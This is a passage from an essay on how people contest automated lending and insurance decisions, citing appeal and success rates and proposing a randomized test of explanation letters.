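An adviser can't replace an explanation to the person affected either. An adviser wouldn't know that the loan applicant had missed one payment, not two. She has to notice the error herself, and the adviser can then help her decide whether to object, find the bank's letter and meet the deadline. The same explanation should therefore go to both, with the technical details in an appendix for the adviser. Huang and Grote suggest extending model cards, the standard summaries of a model's type and performance, to show which features count most on average. That would suit an adviser better than most applicants.

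Many people can't get an adviser. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that American agencies use AI to explain their decisions to claimants and tell them what evidence would strengthen an appeal and how to file one. The system shouldn't recommend whether to appeal, to avoid practising law without a licence, but someone at the second step needs that advice. The agency that refused the claim would also run the system, so it would have a reason to produce explanations that discourage appeals. The paper acknowledges this danger and notes that it also exists when officials write the explanations.

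The lender could make it easier to get help by adding two sentences to its letter:

> Someone else, such as a debt adviser, can object for you. If you give us permission, we will send them everything we have sent you and the data we used.

### Appeal and success rates

Some American institutions that must give people reasons for decisions also record what happens afterwards. A Federal Trade Commission study published in 2012 followed errors in credit reports through to the outcome of disputes. About 1,000 consumers reviewed their reports with a researcher's help and disputed any errors that might matter. The health-policy organisation KFF has counted appeals against insurers that sell plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, and against those that provide Medicare Advantage, a private alternative to the public insurance for older people. Medicare Advantage insurers often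 have to approve treatment in advance.

| Decisions or records | How many people disputed | How many disputes succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Credit reports, FTC study (2012) | 26% of participants | About 80% led to a change in a report |
| Medicare Advantage, refusals of advance approval (2023) | 11.7% of refusals | 81.7% led to a full or partial reversal |
| HealthCare.gov plans, denied claims (2023) | Under 1% of denials | 44% led to a reversal |

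Both kinds of health insurer must give written reasons and tell people how to appeal, but the appeal rate was more than ten times as high in Medicare Advantage. So giving reasons isn't enough to make people appeal, and other differences probably matter more. A patient waiting for treatment has more to gain than one disputing a bill for a past appointment, and a doctor who wants the treatment to go ahead can appeal on the patient's behalf.

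High success rates on appeal don't show that most refusals were wrong. In Medicare Advantage, people appealed about 12 of every 100 refusals and won about 10. The number of reversible refusals could range from about 10 to 98, depending on how many of the other 88 would have been overturned. The true number is somewhere in between, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but some of them don't appeal.

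In the credit study, many successful disputes changed nothing important. About 21% of all participants got a report changed, 13% had a credit score change, and only 5% moved into a better risk category, which could have got them a cheaper loan. The loan applicant would be in the same position if her corrected file had returned 0.21. The study also gave participants help that consumers normally lack, so it doesn't show how many people find and correct errors unaided.

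None of these records shows which decisions involved AI. The credit study dealt with errors in the bureaus' data, regardless of the model a lender applied to that data. Some health insurers use algorithms, and a 2023 lawsuit accuses UnitedHealth of using one to cut off payment for nursing care, an accusation the company disputes. But KFF's figures don't separate refusals that involved an algorithm from the rest.

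Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a user's post must give reasons and disclose whether it used automated means. The user can complain for free, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. Large platforms send their statements of reasons to a public database and separately report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. The database doesn't record whether a user complained about a particular decision, so nobody can use it to find out which reasons led to successful complaints.

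Even complete records couldn't isolate the effect of an explanation, because institutions that write clearer reasons may also make better decisions, have simpler complaint forms or employ more generous reviewers. Measuring that effect requires an experiment that varies only the explanation.

### Why people with a good case give up

Time and money matter most when little is at stake. Suppose an appeal takes four hours, and a person values each hour at 15 euros. The appeal costs her 60 euros, so it is worthwhile only if she would gain more than 600 euros, assuming she thinks she has a 10% chance of winning. If an explanation reveals a clear mistake and raises that chance to 50%, she needs to gain only more than 120. An explanation can therefore increase appeals without making them easier, but disputing a 40-euro bill would still not be worthwhile. The holiday-rental owners reasoned similarly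 when they said that whether they would pay for legal advice depended on the size of the penalty.

An explanation helps people much less if they are afraid to complain, for example about a housing office they depend on. *Contestability on the Margins* studied decisions made without algorithms, so the barriers it describes don't come from AI, and better explanations of AI won't remove them. Lawyers and charity staff helped people deal with these barriers. The researchers suggest that institutions should also do more to prevent wrongful refusals, since people who can't appeal benefit only if the first decision is right.

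An explanation can partly solve the problem of missing evidence by naming the fact in dispute and what would disprove it, but it can't create a document that doesn't exist. The loan applicant is lucky that her bank admitted its mistake in writing. If it had corrected the entry without telling her, she would have to get proof from the bank before the lender's deadline.

The last obstacle to a successful challenge is a reviewer who trusts the system more than the applicant. Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing, so the reviewer should check the applicant's evidence before looking at the lender's reasons or the model's estimate.

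Schmude warns that making decisions easy to contest can create too much administrative work for public bodies. A letter that helps only people whose files contain real errors would add less work than one that encourages everyone to contest, which is another reason to test letters on readers whose files are correct.

### An experiment the lender could run

The lender is well placed to run the missing experiment. It could send each refused applicant either the passable letter or the new one, chosen at random, with the same instructions for objecting. After the deadline for objections, it would order a new credit file for every applicant, correct only the errors that already existed when it made its decision, and rerun the model. This would reveal the wrong refusals that nobody had disputed, and the lender would have to offer those applicants their loans.

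If 2% of refusals turned out to depend on an error, 10,000 refusals would include about 200 such cases, or 100 for each letter. Suppose 10 of the 100 people with the passable letter had already got their refusals reversed, compared with 30 of the 100 with the new one. The new letter's true advantage would then plausibly be between about 9 and 31 percentage points, which is a wide range but enough to show that the letter had helped.

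The lender should also ask the people who didn't object whether they noticed the error and, if so, why they did nothing. If most missed it, the letter needs more work. If most noticed but gave up, the lender could repeat the experiment, sending everyone the new letter and giving half of them the phone number of a free adviser.
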